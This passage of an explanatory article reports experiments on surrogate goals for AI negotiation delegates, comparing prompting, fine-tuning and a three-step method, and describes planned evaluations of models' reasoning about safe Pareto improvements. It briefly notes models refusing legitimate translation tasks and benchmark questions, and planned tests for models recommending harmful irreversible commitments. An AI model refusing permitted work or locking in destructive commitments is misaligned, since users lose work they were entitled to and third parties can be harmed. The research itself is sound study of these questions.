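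(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1).

If the model gives in to the default threat 10 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 11 times out of 20, the squared difference is 0.0025 and the correction is about 0.026, so the estimate is about −0.024. The real squared difference can't be negative, but an estimate that is correct on average must sometimes be too low, which makes it negative when the real difference is close to zero. A negative score is a good sign for a method, though it doesn't prove that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

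### How the methods compared

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For every model, the prompt was much worse than the other methods at matching responses to surrogate threats with responses to default threats.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and default threats | Much the worst | Best | Close second |
| Responses to default threats | Changed noticeably | Little or no change | Little or no change |
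| Resistance to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat | Just over 5 points with reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Large drop for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The three-step method, with or without the specially trained translator, outperformed the prompt. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 generally did better when trained on its own responses than on those of GPT-4, the more capable model. A developer may therefore not need a stronger model to produce the training data.

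The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step method is less reliable. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to do the translation step, perhaps because it involves writing a realistic threat. With this model, the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. If GPT-3.5 mostly refused to translate the more violent threats, those 55 may also have been easier than average.

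To look for side effects, they created 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. In 950 of these the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 somebody plans to burn the money, often as performance art. In each scenario, the model chooses between an action that would save the money and one with some other aim. Some scenarios use the word "threat" to mean a danger, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash.

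The three-step method changed the models' choices least. If the detection step correctly finds no threat, the model receives the same input as it would without a surrogate goal. The fine-tuned models had no such safeguard, and the training data described above contained no scenarios without threats. With the prompt, the choices of models that answered without reasoning changed by more than 10 points, which the researchers consider unacceptable for most purposes. All these figures are root mean squared errors, so they only roughly indicate the typical change and don't show whether the models became more or less inclined to save the money.

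To test whether a surrogate goal made the models worse at other tasks, the researchers gave them 570 questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, 350 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the surrogate goal prompt, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall. The prompt also lowered some models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

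A test of the models' broader attitudes is less informative. It used statements that Ethan Perez and colleagues had generated with language models to reveal a model's personality and goals, such as a desire for power or a willingness to defer to experts. The surrogate goal had little or no effect on which statements the models agreed with, though GPT-4 refused to answer far more often when it had the prompt. But the researchers counted only the 197 statements, out of about 2,200, to which every combination of model and method gave a valid answer. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about a desire for wealth, which is probably the most relevant attitude when the surrogate goal concerns money.

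### How small errors affect the threatener

A delegate can score well on the main measure and still fail to redirect threats. Suppose Bob's delegate uses the three-step method, but the detection step misses one surrogate threat in twenty. When that happens, the delegate treats the threat as pointless and refuses. If it gives in to default threats 70% of the time, it gives in to surrogate threats 66.5% of the time. The squared difference is just 0.0012.

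In the earlier example, Alice would then expect 29.9 from the surrogate threat and 32 from the default threat, so she would go back to threatening Bob's business. If the delegate had instead given in 3.5 points too often, its score would have been the same, but Alice would have preferred the surrogate threat. Developers who test a surrogate goal should therefore report the direction of the errors as well as their size.

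Bob could compensate by making his delegate slightly less willing to give in to default threats. Oesterheld and colleagues say all their methods could easily include this adjustment.

With the three-step method, Bob could also adjust the translation. If the model translated a threat to burn $100 into a default threat that would cost Alice $110, she could get the effect of a $110 threat while risking only $100. This would be a version of DiGiovanni's concession-equivalent policy, even though the model making the final decision has no goal of preventing money from being burned.

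### From prepared scenarios to real threats

The experiment shows that developers can get a language model to treat two kinds of threat very similarly without much effect on its other behaviour. It doesn't show that this would protect anyone, because the scenarios specify the threat and no threatener takes part. So it can't show whether Alice would switch to burning money, or whether she would demand more after switching.

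Nobody tested whether a counterpart would believe that a delegate had the surrogate goal. The three-step method may have an advantage here, since Bob could let Alice read the prompts and the code that connects the three calls. She would still need evidence that Bob was using this system and wouldn't replace it before the delegate responded. With a fine-tuned model, she would have nothing comparable to read and would have to rely on testing it.

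The models are also old. The researchers fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper came out. Newer models might follow the simple prompt more accurately, which would reduce the advantage of the other methods. But they might also be more likely to work out that burned money does the user no harm, and so refuse. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar test on newer models.

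Translation is easier in these scenarios than it would often be in practice. The text about David's restaurant mentions that the company could spread rumours, and what this would cost, before anyone makes a threat, so the translator only has to put this information back into the threat. A real threatener who went straight to burning money might never reveal what else they had considered. They might also exaggerate, for example by claiming that they would otherwise have burned down the restaurant, hoping that the delegate would give in more often.

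GPT-4 also wrote subtle, obvious, calm or aggressive versions of the threats, and others in which the threatener argues that the target ought to care about burned money. The researchers didn't use these variations in their reported results. Subtle threats could be a particular problem for the detection step, because a threat it misses goes to the final step as if it were pointless.

### Threats with no clear equivalent

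In every scenario, the model can either give in or refuse. Its answer to the translated threat therefore applies to the real one without being translated back. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a target often has other options. If Alice threatens to run negative advertisements about Bob's business, his delegate might refuse and pay for positive advertisements to limit the damage. If she threatens to burn money instead, it's not obvious what the delegate should do.

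Suppose the positive advertisements would cost Bob 20 and prevent half of the damage. When Alice burns money, there is no damage to prevent, so buying the advertisements would waste 20. But if the delegate can save the 20, it loses less by refusing a surrogate threat than by refusing a default one, and it may refuse more often. To keep the delegate's incentives the same, Bob would have to assign it a loss, when Alice burns money, that covers both the cost of the advertisements and the damage they would not have prevented.

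Longer negotiations would require many such decisions. If the system translated a threat to burn money into a threat to spread rumours, the delegate might reply that it will sue for defamation, which makes no sense as a response to the original threat. The system would have to rewrite each reply to fit what Alice had actually said, then translate her next message to fit the delegate's version of the conversation.

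Third parties can also complicate the comparison, because they may respond to a default threat by helping the target resist or by pressing them to give in. If a factory owner threatens to close a plant unless the town cuts its taxes, the workers have a reason to get involved, but not if the owner threatens to burn money instead. The town's delegate would then have to imagine how the workers would have reacted to a threat to close the plant.

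Even a simple threat may have no obvious equivalent if nobody knows what it would cost. This is the private-information problem from *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A language model that translates threats would have to guess, and a wrong guess could lead Alice either to return to the default threat or to make more threats.

When no response is clearly correct, researchers can't calculate the mean squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract from the delegate with surrogate threats and with default threats. Researchers could let an AI threatener bargain freely with both versions of a delegate, then compare what each side ends up with. They could also see whether the threatener chose the surrogate threat when both threats were available.

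### Testing whether models would use SPIs

The three-step method works by keeping the model that makes the decision unaware of the surrogate goal. An AI delegate that chooses its own commitments would need to understand why such arrangements are useful. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes plans to test whether current models understand this, and whether they endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) later.

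Some of the planned tests concern behaviour, such as whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. For example, a user might ask for help binding an AI agent to demand 60% of a disputed resource whatever happens. A careful model could point out that the commitment should leave room for a less destructive way to settle a conflict. DiGiovanni counts a harmful commitment as a failure even if the user specifically asked for it.

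Other tests check how well a model understands SPIs. A model might read a definition of an SPI and still misidentify one, or reject a good SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It might also be overconfident about questions that experts haven't settled, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs when it has the time and tools to do so.

Deciding what counts as a mistake will be difficult, because a model can have good reasons to turn down an SPI. For instance, the other side might change its demands in response, which is still an open problem in the theory. DiGiovanni therefore wants to look for unambiguous failures. He plans to start with simple conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually to more realistic settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. He also wants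 to find out whether simply giving models good explanations of SPIs beforehand helps them do better.

The center would like to share the results with safety teams at AI companies. But DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much researchers can learn about future models from today's. He also worries that training models to avoid these failures could have harmful side effects, which is one reason to target narrow mistakes instead of a model's general style of bargaining.

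The center is separately developing a benchmark of how well models can do research on SPIs. In one type of task, a model has to find where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". In another, it has to find and fix errors in theoretical claims. The center plans to use the benchmark internally for now, partly because training models on it might improve conceptual reasoning that is also useful for dangerous purposes.

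The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. His follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), outlines a workflow for the tests, possible next steps after his first attempts and a rough standard for what counts as a clear failure. He invites collaborators to join him in a private code repository.
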